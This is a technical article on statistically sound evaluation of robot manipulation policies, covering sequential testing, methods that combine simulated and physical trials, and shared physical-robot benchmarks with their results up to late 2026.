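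The team applied STEP to the recorded results of several physical experiments:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping up a spill, new objects or familiar ones | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Folding a towel, shorter or longer training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Carrot on a plate, more or less clutter | 59% and 68% | undecided after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | undecided after 100 |

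The ranges in the first two rows come from different values of N, between 50 and 500. A larger N delays the decision slightly but lets the tester run more trials if the policies turn out to be close. For the two carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a tester would need to allow for about 500 trials per policy, if the true rates equal the observed ones. An "undecided" result does not mean that the policies are equally good.

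STEP handles only success or failure, not progress scores, and assumes that trials are independent. Stopping early also tends to make the observed difference between policies larger than the true one, because testing ends when one policy is well ahead. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know which version to keep, but a customer who needs to know the success rate should ask for a fixed number of trials.

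The Toyota study also used a sequential test, and it corrected for the number of policies. With k policies there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and each pair is another chance of a false positive. Three policies make three pairs, so the team divided the 5% limit on false positives by three for each pair. It did not correct for the number of tasks, so its pooled results are more reliable than its results for any single task.

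### What the Toyota team found

The study tested whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks first. The team pretrained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of its own tasks. It tested this policy unchanged, along with copies fine-tuned (trained further) on one task each. It compared both with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

Three of the tasks were fairly simple: putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, turning a mug the right way up and pushing a coaster to a mug. The team tested all three in familiar conditions and with unfamiliar objects, and two of them at a different robot station as well. They ran each of three policies 50 times in each of these eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 physical trials. They ran another 500 trials to compare fine-tuned and single-task policies on five harder tasks, such as slicing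 an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. In the last 100, they tested policies fine-tuned with less data for setting a breakfast table.

With all tasks combined, the fine-tuned policies did better than the single-task ones in every condition, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. In familiar conditions, fine-tuning gave a statistically clear advantage in two of the three simple tasks and two of the five hard ones, though the fine-tuned policy clearly got further through the stages on four of the hard tasks. The single-task policy never finished setting the breakfast table. A policy fine-tuned with only 15% of the demonstrations for that task made more progress than the single-task policy trained with all of them.

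The success rates are a poor measure of how useful these policies would be in a kitchen. The team chose difficult tasks and aimed for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easier to see. The team could have raised or lowered all the rates by changing the range of starting arrangements.

The institute has since run a larger study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which tested 89 policies in 2,835 physical trials and 58,000 simulated ones to find out which kinds of extra training data help. Adding data from other types of robot and general image-and-text data helped considerably. Converting the robot's movements into discrete symbols, a popular technique, gave no statistically significant benefit. Small experiments can rarely support a negative finding like this, because they would probably miss a benefit even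 if one existed.

### Where the simulator and the robots disagreed

The 2025 study's main conclusion was that fine-tuned policies beat single-task ones when results were pooled over tasks, and this held both in simulation and on physical robots. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation but worse on the robots, both in familiar conditions and at a different station. Testing only in simulation would therefore have made fine-tuning look less necessary than it was.

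For single tasks the differences were much larger. These are the success rates, in percent, for the two tasks with the biggest gaps:

| Task and policy | Simulator | Robot | Robot, with the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5 | 44 | 20 |
| Kiwi, pretrained | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9 | 82 | 70 |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5 | 84 | 46 |
| Mug, pretrained | 48.5 | 56 | 28 |
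| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5 | 88 | 50 |

The time limit accounts for most of the gap between simulated and physical success on the mug task for the single-task and fine-tuned policies, but not for the pretrained policy. That policy's physical success rate drops to 28%, well below its 48.5% in simulation. The simulator ranked it first of the three, but it came last on the physical robots, with or without the time limit.

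The kiwi results differ even more between simulation and the physical robots. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy scored slightly below the single-task one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the robots, it succeeded almost twice as often as the single-task policy. The team can only partly explain this. In the simulator, the fine-tuned policy often failed to move before time ran out, while on the robots it started almost immediately. The training data may be the reason, because the simulated demonstrations contained many more motionless moments at the start (11.7% of the data, against 3.3% for the physical ones). If so, a more accurate physical model of kiwis would not have fixed the main problem.

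### What a good laboratory trial leaves open

A confidence interval covers only the chance involved in the trials. Training involves chance too, and two networks trained on the same data can perform differently. If w stands for the parameters of a trained network, the success rate of a training method is

p(success | data) = ∫ p(success | w) p(w | data) dw,

an average over all the networks that the method might produce. The Toyota team's intervals describe how well particular networks performed, but not how much another training run might have changed the result. It left this out because training and testing many copies would have been very expensive. Since the fine-tuned policies won across several tasks, each with its own newly trained networks, luck in fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation for the overall result. But all of them started from the same pretrained policy, and a second one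 might have been better or worse.

The result is also specific to the rooms and robots tested. Toyota's trials at different stations used the same model of arm in the same organisation, and the eight failures after the laboratory was reorganised show how much can change even within one room. Trials in many laboratories would cover more rooms and operators, but a customer's kitchen would still be an untested setting.

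A laboratory trial also does not show how a robot performs after months of use. The Toyota team recalibrated the cameras and robots every week, which few households would do. Testing the policies in random order keeps wear from favouring one of them, but it does not show how a policy will perform with a gripper that has closed on cups 50,000 times.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. If a robot fails with probability q, it will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 1%, a tester needs enough flawless trials to make

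0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 299. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it takes 2,995. At the 14.8 trials an hour that NVIDIA measured for conventional testing, that is about 200 hours on one robot station, and a test of apple slicing would also use up 2,995 apples. One failure is enough to spoil the result. With a single failure, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

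Simulated trials can somewhat reduce the number of physical trials needed, by 20–25% in one set of experiments, but they can't reduce it from thousands to dozens. The calculation of how many trials are needed also assumes that failures are independent and conditions stay the same. A loose joint, for example, can cause ten failures in one afternoon after months without any.

Suppose a household robot puts away 20 cups a day. If it drops one in a thousand, the family loses a cup about every 50 days. If a laboratory tests the robot on 50 cups and it drops none, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that the robot drops fewer than 5.8% of cups. It could still drop more than one a day.

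## Combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones

A laboratory may have time for 60 physical trials of a policy and enough computing power for thousands of simulated ones. On their own, the physical trials give a wide confidence interval, and the simulated trials may give a precise but wrong answer. Testers can combine the two by using the physical trials to measure and correct the simulator's error. This gives a valid estimate with any simulator, but it reduces the number of physical trials needed only if the simulator can predict which starting arrangements the robot will struggle with.

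### Correcting the simulator's average

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, a name that dates from 2023. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* mentions an early use in astronomy, where people classify a few pictures of galaxies as spiral or not and a computer program classifies many more. The human classifications show how often the program is wrong. The paper applies the same idea to robots, with a simulator in place of the program, and calls the resulting method SureSim.

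Suppose a tester wants to know a policy's average progress score for putting a cup in a rack. The tester draws 1,060 starting arrangements at random and runs the policy from each one in the simulator. They then pick 60 of these arrangements at random and repeat them on the robot. Each of the 60 now has two scores, and the average difference between them estimates the simulator's error. The last step is to add this difference to the simulator's average over the other 1,000 arrangements. If Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the physical and simulated scores in paired trial i, and Sⱼ is the score in one of the simulated trials without a partner, the estimate is

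μ̂ = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ),

with N = 1,000 and n = 60. Say the simulated average over the 1,000 trials is 0.70. In the 60 paired trials, the robot averages 0.60 and the simulator 0.72, so the simulator scores 0.12 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

The estimate of 0.58 is lower than the robot's own average of 0.60 because the simulator scored the 60 paired arrangements 0.02 higher than the rest. This suggests that they happened to be slightly easy, so the robot's average on them is probably slightly too high. The simulator affects the estimate only through this difference. If every simulated score had been 0.3 lower, the two simulated averages would have been 0.40 and 0.42, and the estimate would still be 0.58.

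The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the simulator is wrong. Because the tester picked the 60 arrangements at random, the simulator's average over them has the same expected value as its average over the other 1,000, and the two cancel:

E[μ̂] = E[S] + E[R] − E[S] = E[R].

Calling an estimate unbiased means only that its errors would average out over many repetitions of the experiment. Combining the physical trials with a simulator that produced random numbers would also give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one than the physical trials alone.

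### How good the simulator has to be

Suppose the physical and simulated scores both have a standard deviation of 0.35 from trial to trial. With the 60 physical trials alone, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 0.35/√60 = 0.045. The variance of the combined estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(μ̂) = σ_S²/N + (σ_R² + σ_S² − 2rσ_Rσ_S)/n,

where σ_R and σ_S are the two standard deviations and r is the correlation between the physical and simulated scores in the same trial. With r = 0.7, this is 0.1225/1,000 + 0.0735/60 = 0.00135, so the standard error falls to 0.037. Physical trials alone would need 91 trials to reach that precision, so the 1,000 simulated trials have replaced about 31 physical ones.

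More simulated trials would add little. They would shrink the first part of the formula, but the second part depends on the 60 pairs, which are the tester's only measurements of the simulator's error. Even with a million simulated trials, the standard error would be 0.035.

A poor simulator can make this second part larger than the variance of the physical trials alone. When the two standard deviations are equal, the second part is 2σ²(1 − r)/n, and the physical trials alone have a variance of σ²/n. The combined estimate can only be better if

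2(1 − r) < 1, which means r > 0.5.

With 1,000 simulated trials rather than an unlimited number, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator unless r exceeds 0.53. The threshold is lower if the simulated scores vary less than the physical ones.

### Giving the simulator less weight

A tester can avoid most of this harm by multiplying every simulated score by a weight β:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − βSᵢ) + β × (1/N) Σ Sⱼ.

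With β = 1 this is the plain method, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. Statisticians call this technique control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it to robots and self-driving cars. With the best β, the variance is

(σ_R²/n) × [1 − r² × N/(N + n)],

so with unlimited simulation the variance of the physical trials shrinks by a factor of 1 − r². In the cup example, the standard error would be 0.033 instead of 0.037. The table shows how many paired trials give the same precision as 100 physical trials without a simulator, assuming equal standard deviations and unlimited simulation:

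| Correlation between single trials | Plain method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The last column, where simulation never does any harm, assumes that the tester knows the best weight. In practice, the tester has to estimate it from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, the weighted method then beats physical trials alone only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 with 60 pairs and 0.24 with 20. They also showed that using the same pairs to choose the weight and compute the estimate introduces a bias and can make the confidence interval too narrow. A tester can avoid this by splitting the pairs into halves and using each half to choose the weight for the other. This raises the threshold to 0.19 with 60 pairs, which is still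 far below 0.5.

### What SureSim saved

The SureSim team tested two policies on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, and took more than 2,100 other models from an existing library for the additional simulated trials. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it with other objects. The other was a version of π0 that the team had trained to put seven objects in a box. Each estimate used 60 pairs of physical and simulated trials.

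| Policy | Correlation | Variance of robot's scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the 60 robot scores was an average over five attempts with the same object, so the 60 pairs took 300 physical attempts. This averaging made the correlation a little higher, because averages are easier to predict than single attempts. For π0, each robot score came from one attempt.

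For the last row, the team left out the hardest starting position. Without it, the robot's average score was 0.98, so there was hardly any variation to predict, and the simulator did not predict the few poor scores. The differences varied twice as much as the robot's own scores, and no amount of simulation helped. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, also cites this case as evidence that the gain depends on how well simulated results predict the paired physical ones. The problem may become more common as policies improve, because a policy that nearly always succeeds leaves only occasional failures for a simulator to predict.

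The savings are smaller than the drop in variance would ideally allow. For the tomato policy, the variance fell by 48%, which would ideally save 48% of the physical trials. Part of the shortfall comes from SureSim's strict guarantee, which holds for any number of trials and requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1. The difference between two such scores can range from −1 to 1, and this wider range widens the intervals.

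### Driving and walking

Sim2Val saved far more real testing in driving. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. They had both real and simulated results for 138 intersection scenes, and only simulated results for another 781. For the car's distance from the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 scenes to reach the same precision. In three other comparisons, involving curvy roads or the car's position in its lane, the variance fell by 70–82%. The correlation is probably so high because the simulation starts from a recording of the same road and traffic. A simulation of a cup has no such recording to start from, and whether the cup slips may depend on friction that nobody has measured.

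The results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. The team measured how closely the robot followed a commanded speed and direction in 200 two-second runs, and paired each run with a simulated one. The correlation between the real and simulated errors was 0.07, and 400 additional simulated runs reduced the variance by only 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. Its predictions correlated with the real errors at 0.62, though much of this improvement may come from knowing the command rather than from the simulator.

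Luo and colleagues calculate that 145 paired runs could now replace 200 real ones. But training the model took another 50 pairs, so the total is 195, a saving of five runs. The measured variance fell by about 6%, which also suggests a small saving. Training such a model makes more sense when a developer already has suitable pairs from earlier tests.

### Whether the intervals can be trusted

SureSim argues that Sim2Val's confidence intervals are not guaranteed to be valid in small samples. Sim2Val estimates the variance from the available pairs and then treats that estimate as exact. If the estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow, and a tester with 20 pairs has no way to detect the error.

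To check this, the SureSim team used two versions of a simulator with different lighting. It treated one as the real world and estimated its true average from 400 separate trials. As the team added simulated trials, the share of Sim2Val intervals that contained this average appeared to fall. The check is only approximate, because 400 trials don't give the true average exactly, but the mathematical objection doesn't depend on it, and Mani and colleagues found the same weakness in a closely related method. This weakness matters most when the gain from simulation is small. In the driving example, a slightly too narrow interval would hardly change the conclusion, but a 10% error in the width could cancel most of what SureSim saved.

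SureSim avoids the problem, but its intervals are wider. With 60 physical trials of the tomato policy and no simulation, its 90% interval is 0.187 wide, whereas the usual normal approximation would give about 0.14.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, propose a way to keep the guarantee without pairing any trials. For every possible value m of the robot's true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against m before each physical trial. If the robot then scores y, the gambler's wealth W changes to

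W × [1 + λ(y − m)],

where λ is the stake. If m is the true average, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The 95% interval therefore consists of the values of m against which the gambler has never reached 20 dollars. A set of simulators determines the stakes, and those that predicted the earlier physical results best have the most influence. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the guarantee holds because only physical results change the gambler's wealth.

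In tests that included a walking humanoid and a robot inserting a peg, the betting method's intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, some of which used no simulation. With ten or fewer physical trials, they were only 10% narrower. The nine did not include SureSim, which needs paired trials, so the team could apply it only in the humanoid test. In that test, the betting method's intervals were also narrower than SureSim's.

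### Why a simulator can rank policies well and still save few trials

Across policies, the results of several simulators correlate with physical results at above 0.9. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.983 for a video world model tested on six policies, with 90 sessions each. This correlation is between the average scores of different policies, but the formula 1 − r² needs the correlation between single trials of one policy. The 0.983 therefore does not show that simulation can replace 97% of physical trials, as putting it into the formula would suggest.

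Imagine a simulator that gets every policy's success rate exactly right but cannot predict any individual trial. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the physical and simulated results are like tosses of two separate coins, each with a 60% chance of heads. The correlation between single trials is zero. Across policies, however, the correlation between average scores is roughly

r = σ_P² / (σ_P² + v/m),

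where σ_P is the spread of the policies' true success rates, v the average variance of a single trial, and m the number of trials per policy in each world. If the success rates have an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, v is 0.21. With 50 trials per policy, r is 0.90, and with 500 it is 0.99. Averaging removes the luck of individual trials and leaves the differences between policies. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) similarly found that its correlations became stable when it averaged simulated results over 200 random starting arrangements.

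This simulator's good record with other policies doesn't prove that it is right about a new one, so testers have to check by running the new policy on the robot. They would need no physical trials if they knew the simulator was exactly right. A simulator that cannot predict individual trials doesn't make the physical trials more informative.

Xu and colleagues published paired results from which one can calculate the correlation between single trials. In 60 grasping trials with π0.5, the robot and the simulator both succeeded 29 times, both failed 12 times and disagreed 19 times, which gives a correlation of 0.32. The correlation for π0 was 0.48. Both are below 0.5, so the plain method should not have helped. Yet the team reports that, for π0.5, the method cut the standard deviation of three estimates, each based on 20 physical trials, from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. Based on the paired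 results, the corrected estimates should have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Three estimates are too few to measure the spread, so the improvement may largely be luck.

Even a perfect simulator would have trouble predicting the result of a single trial, because a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same arrangement. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time from half of the arrangements and 30% of the time from the other half. The results of two physical trials from the same arrangement would have a correlation of only 0.375. Results from a perfect simulator run once per arrangement would correlate no more strongly with the physical results, so using them with the plain method would make the estimate worse.

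Running the simulator many times from each arrangement helps because the average shows how difficult that arrangement is. In this example, averaging raises the correlation to 0.61, and the simulator can save up to 37.5% of the physical trials. The remaining variation is chance, which no simulator can predict from the starting arrangement. SureSim similarly averaged 20 simulated runs for each physical trial, with starting positions varied slightly around the physical one. It also gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and in the physical trials to make its choices more alike.

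### Which conditions the estimate covers

The correction applies only to the conditions in which the tester measured it. Suppose the 60 paired trials took place in a laboratory, where the simulator scored 0.12 too high, but a buyer wants to know how the robot will do in ordinary kitchens. If the simulator scores 0.30 too high there, a simulated average of 0.70 corresponds to a real average of 0.40. The interval around the corrected estimate of 0.58 would not reflect this larger error, and simulating a thousand more kitchens would not help, because the correction would still come from the laboratory.

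This condition is hard to meet even in a careful study. SureSim's additional simulated objects came from a different collection than its physical ones. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in the simulated copies of the physical trials but 0.77 with the additional objects, so the method lowers the estimate of the robot's average score from about 0.83 to 0.78. This adjustment is right if the physical objects are like a random sample from the larger collection; otherwise, it is an error that the confidence interval doesn't cover. The team treated its 120 objects as an approximation because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

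In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) remove the need for pairs but keep this condition. They train a network to predict a trial's result, using data from simulators, older policies or other places, and then correct its predictions with physical results. For a block-stacking task, they trained the network on 5,000 simulated trials and 100 physical ones, and added 200 photographs of real arrangements that the robot never attempted. Exact pairs would have required special equipment to measure where each block was. In a driving example, test results from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%. The American results could improve the network's predictions, but correcting those predictions still required results from German roads.

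These methods also estimate averages, which can hide rare failures. If a robot drops one cup in a thousand, there is a 94% chance that it will drop none in 60 paired trials. Those trials could then give a precise estimate of the average score without showing whether the simulator can predict a drop.

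## Shared benchmarks on physical robots

The Toyota team could compare its policies because it ran them all on the same robots in the same sessions. Another laboratory, with different cups, cameras and tables, could not tell whether its own policy was better by comparing success rates with Toyota's. Shared benchmarks try to solve this problem with common rules, but they differ in what they keep the same. RoboArena matches conditions only within each pair of trials. RoboDojo and RoboChallenge run every policy on centrally managed robots. VLA-REPLICA gives laboratories a cheap robot station to copy.

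### Blind comparisons in many laboratories

In 2021, a project called RB2 combined rankings from several laboratories, but teams had to retrain every policy for each new laboratory and task. A generalist policy can at least attempt a task in a room where it was not trained. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) relied on this to set up a network of seven universities and research institutions that all used the same model of robot arm.

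An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and doesn't reveal their names. The evaluator then arranges any scene they like, such as a cup beside a dish rack, and writes an instruction. They run one policy, restore the scene and run the other. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, choose the one they preferred and explain why. The next comparison can involve a different task in a different building.

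Evaluators run both policies at the same table within minutes of each other, so a scratched lens or a worn gripper affects them about equally. The tasks, rooms, lighting and evaluators deliberately vary between comparisons, because a generalist policy should be able to cope with such changes. However, this means RoboArena can't be used to measure the effect of changing only the camera angle. Atreya and colleagues see it as a complement to smaller controlled experiments.

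Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Preferences therefore contain information that the score misses. Using them also makes the ranking depend partly on the evaluators' taste, which may not matter to a factory that only counts finished parts.

The first study compared seven policies in 612 pairs of trials. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy in fewer places. About 100 comparisons were enough for RoboArena's ranking to match the reference well.

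This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference ranking comes from the same scenes and includes the same trials. But the conventional test's poor match with that ranking still matters to anyone choosing a generalist policy, since they want to know how the policy performs across many rooms. Simulator developers, including NVIDIA, now check their own rankings against RoboArena's.

### From preferences to a ranking

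Suppose evaluators preferred policy A to policy B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B to C in 15 of another 20. The Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies well-known chatbot rankings, gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A's odds against B are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, so θ_A − θ_B = ln 3 = 1.10. B leads C by the same amount. Adding the two differences, the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. Leaderboards often convert abilities to the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A leads B by 191 points on this scale.

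The prediction for A and C depends on the assumption that a single number describes each policy. If A is best with cups and C with towels, the odds change with the task. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that tasks fall into a few hidden groups. They use only the preferences to estimate how difficult each group is and how well each policy handles it. The resulting ranking matched the reference ranking better than those from ordinary Bradley-Terry or Elo.

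Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, a larger benchmark with the same kind of blind comparisons, use success and failure instead of preferences. They assume that a policy with ability θ completes a task of difficulty β with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

For example, two policies with abilities 0 and 1 would succeed 95% and 98% of the time on an easy task (β = −3), and 0.7% and 1.8% of the time on a very hard one (β = 5). A comparison on either task will usually end in a draw. On a task with β = 0.5, the success rates are 38% and 62%, so each comparison is much more informative. Most tasks come up only once, so the method starts from the operator's rating of the task's difficulty, from 1 to 10, and adjusts it when both policies succeed or both fail.

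RoboColosseum also saves trials by choosing which policies to compare next. The uncertainty about a pair shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons n, so one more comparison reduces it by an amount proportional to

1/√n − 1/√(n + 1).

If two pairs have equally variable results, one more comparison reduces uncertainty about 30 times as much for a pair with 10 comparisons as for one with 100. This method reproduced about 90% of the final order with 400–500 comparisons, while random pairing needed roughly 1,000.

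None of these methods turns a ranking into a success rate. In RoboColosseum, MolmoAct2 ranked first of five VLAs in all six task categories. Its expected score against a hypothetical average system would be 58–77%, counting a draw as half a win, but it completed only 6–13% of its tasks.

### Paid operators in homes, offices and factories

RoboArena relies on students and other volunteers, who have their own research to do. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators instead. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the project collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and libraries and food courts. It tested five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and three general language models.

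*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the partners plan to publish every trial, including failures. O'Shei expects the failures to be more useful than another leaderboard, because ordinary training data rarely shows a robot how to recover when its grip slips. A full record would also let others rescore the trials and check whether a team had reported only its best attempts. The first results came out in November.

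Varied trials take a lot of labour. The operators ran nearly 14,000 trials in 41 days, including those on a fixed set of tasks. If all 30 had worked every day, each would have averaged about 11 trials a day, fewer than NVIDIA ran in an hour of conventional testing at a fixed station. The comparison is rough because the operators also recorded demonstrations and set up robots in new places.

To see whether the ranking depended on the sites, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For a research-grade Franka arm and a pair of YAM arms, about 85% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, a much cheaper arm, only 59% were, and chance alone would give 50%. The cause may be the arm, the tasks, or systems that were too close in ability to separate.

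The team also ranked the systems using random subsets of the data. Matching 90% of the final order took about 1,100 comparisons on average, and matching 95% took about 4,800. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so at 90% agreement about three pairs are still ordered differently. RoboArena seemed to need far fewer comparisons, but it measured success mainly by correlation, which a few clearly weak policies can inflate. Because the subsets come from the same data as the final ranking, this analysis measures how stable the ranking is, not whether it is right.

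### Bringing every policy to the same robots

With a central test site, developers don't need to own a robot, and every policy is tested on the same hardware. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) describes ten robots of four types that developers control over the internet. The robot sends camera images to the developer's computer, which runs the policy and sends back movement commands. Developers therefore don't have to hand over their model or make it run on someone else's machine.

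The operators still have a large influence on the results. Yakefu and colleagues had three groups of people test the same policies on two tasks. The first group had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to set up similar scenes. The second had only read the instructions, and its results were erratic. The third group, the policies' own developers, got the best results. One of them had found where the robot could usually handle a box, and kept putting the box there while seeming to vary its position at random.

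RoboChallenge therefore makes operators match the live camera image to a reference image, as Toyota did. The reference images come from demonstrations that are not in the training data. The team found that this gave steadier results than even the experienced operators had achieved. The method doesn't control for changing daylight or slow camera shifts, which the team regards as disturbances that a good policy should handle.

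Because developers connect to the robots remotely, the organisers cannot check which model is running on a developer's computer. A developer could enter a generalist policy but secretly use a separate policy for each task, or even have a person steer the robot. Yakefu and colleagues rely on developers to be honest and encourage them to release their models.

RoboDojo has stricter rules. Its physical part, RoboDojo-RealEval, has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot, with 100 training demonstrations and ten trials per task. The arms, cameras and lights stay in fixed positions, and the scorers don't know which policy they are judging. Developers can appeal against a score, and they must release the model and its code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. Under the rules published in July 2026, a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore appear only in a separate list.

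These controls make the overall results fairly repeatable. Chen and colleagues, who built RoboDojo, tested three policies three times each, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Results for individual tasks varied much more, which is normal with ten trials. A complete test takes under three and a half hours, not counting the scoring. But this precision applies to 18 tasks at carefully lit stations, so RoboColosseum's less precise results may be more useful to someone who wants a robot for a dim kitchen.

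A central physical test can also reveal dangerous behaviour. One policy, DM0, sent such unstable commands to the arms that operators had to watch it closely or step in. Jerky movements that might only lower the score in a simulator can break a physical robot's arm or make it hit someone.

### Cheap stations and automatic tests

Laboratories that build their own copy of a test station don't have to queue for a central robot or rely on a large network. VLA-REPLICA, from 2026, uses the SO-101 arm in a low-cost set-up that laboratories in different places can rebuild. The newsletter *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues for the same approach with mobile robots. It suggests robots that cost less than a tenth as much as earlier ones, and written rules for scattering objects around each laboratory.

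Stations built from identical parts can still differ, because someone has to assemble each arm, aim its cameras and calibrate it, and the rooms and operators are different. Cheap robots may also need more repairs. At RoboChallenge, the cheaper arms broke down much more often than the industrial UR5. A copied station is probably most useful if each laboratory first runs the same reference policy and checks that it gets the expected score.

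Automation can reduce the labour in any of these designs. AutoEval uses a second policy to reset scenes and a trained model to judge success from camera images, so a robot can run trials with little human help. This limits the tasks to those a robot can reliably undo, such as putting a cup in a rack, and rules out tasks like slicing an apple. If the reset policy tends to leave the cup in the same few places, the trials will also cover less of the table than the tester intended.

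Scoring is easier to automate than resetting because it can be done after the trial and away from the robot. The PRM-as-a-Judge project used an AI model to score policies again from published RoboChallenge videos, and last updated its results in March 2026. If a benchmark publishes its recordings, anyone can repeat the scoring with a better model without using more robot time.

### The standings at the end of 2026

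Success rates from different benchmarks don't belong in one ranking. π0.5 has taken part in several of them after training on demonstrations of the test tasks, with these results:

| Benchmark and robot | Date | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge, four types of robot | October 2025 | 42.7% |
| RoboDojo, three types of two-armed robot | July 2026 | 12.8% |
| RoboColosseum, two YAM arms | October 2026 | 93.6% |
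| RoboColosseum, Franka arm | October 2026 | 84.0% |
| RoboColosseum, SO-101 arm | October 2026 | 77.6% |
| RoboColosseum, G1 humanoid | October 2026 | 0% |

These differences are probably due mainly to the choice of tasks. RoboDojo's tasks include inserting a charger and taking apart LEGO bricks. People teleoperating the same robots succeeded in every RoboDojo trial, so the hardware can do the tasks. As of 3 July, π0.5 led the RoboDojo leaderboard with 23 successes in 180 trials, followed by InternVLA-A1 with 13, a gap that could be due to chance.

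The ranking of the policies also depends on the test. After training on the RoboColosseum tasks, π0.5 was the best of five VLAs on the Franka arm. In the blind comparisons, where policies had no such training, it came last of the five on the same type of arm. Across the three types of arm, the two kinds of test gave the same order for only 13 of 30 pairs of policies, when chance would give about 15. The tests used different tasks, scoring and versions of the policies, so the disagreement has several possible causes. But a developer who plans to train a policy for a specific job should not choose one based on tests done without such training.

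General language models did well in the blind comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating on the SO-101 and YAM arms, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest on the Franka. The language model made more progress in 394 of 901 comparisons between a language model and a VLA, the VLA made more in 265, and the rest were draws. Grok 4.7, the third language model, did worse than the VLAs it faced. No system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category.

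The success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1–4 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9–10. Operators submit these ratings along with their verdicts, so watching two robots fail may lead them to rate a task as harder. Even so, 30.7% on the easier tasks is too low for a robot that has to work unsupervised.

Newer models have since overtaken these. In October, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, combines results from several benchmarks into one rating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the top-rated policy two years earlier, are about 100 to 1 in its favor.

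These odds are weak evidence of whether Astra can finish a job. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses physical robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees. Both figures appear to include the failed attempts. If so, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground projects almost the same time and cost per completed task if the model succeeds nine times in ten.

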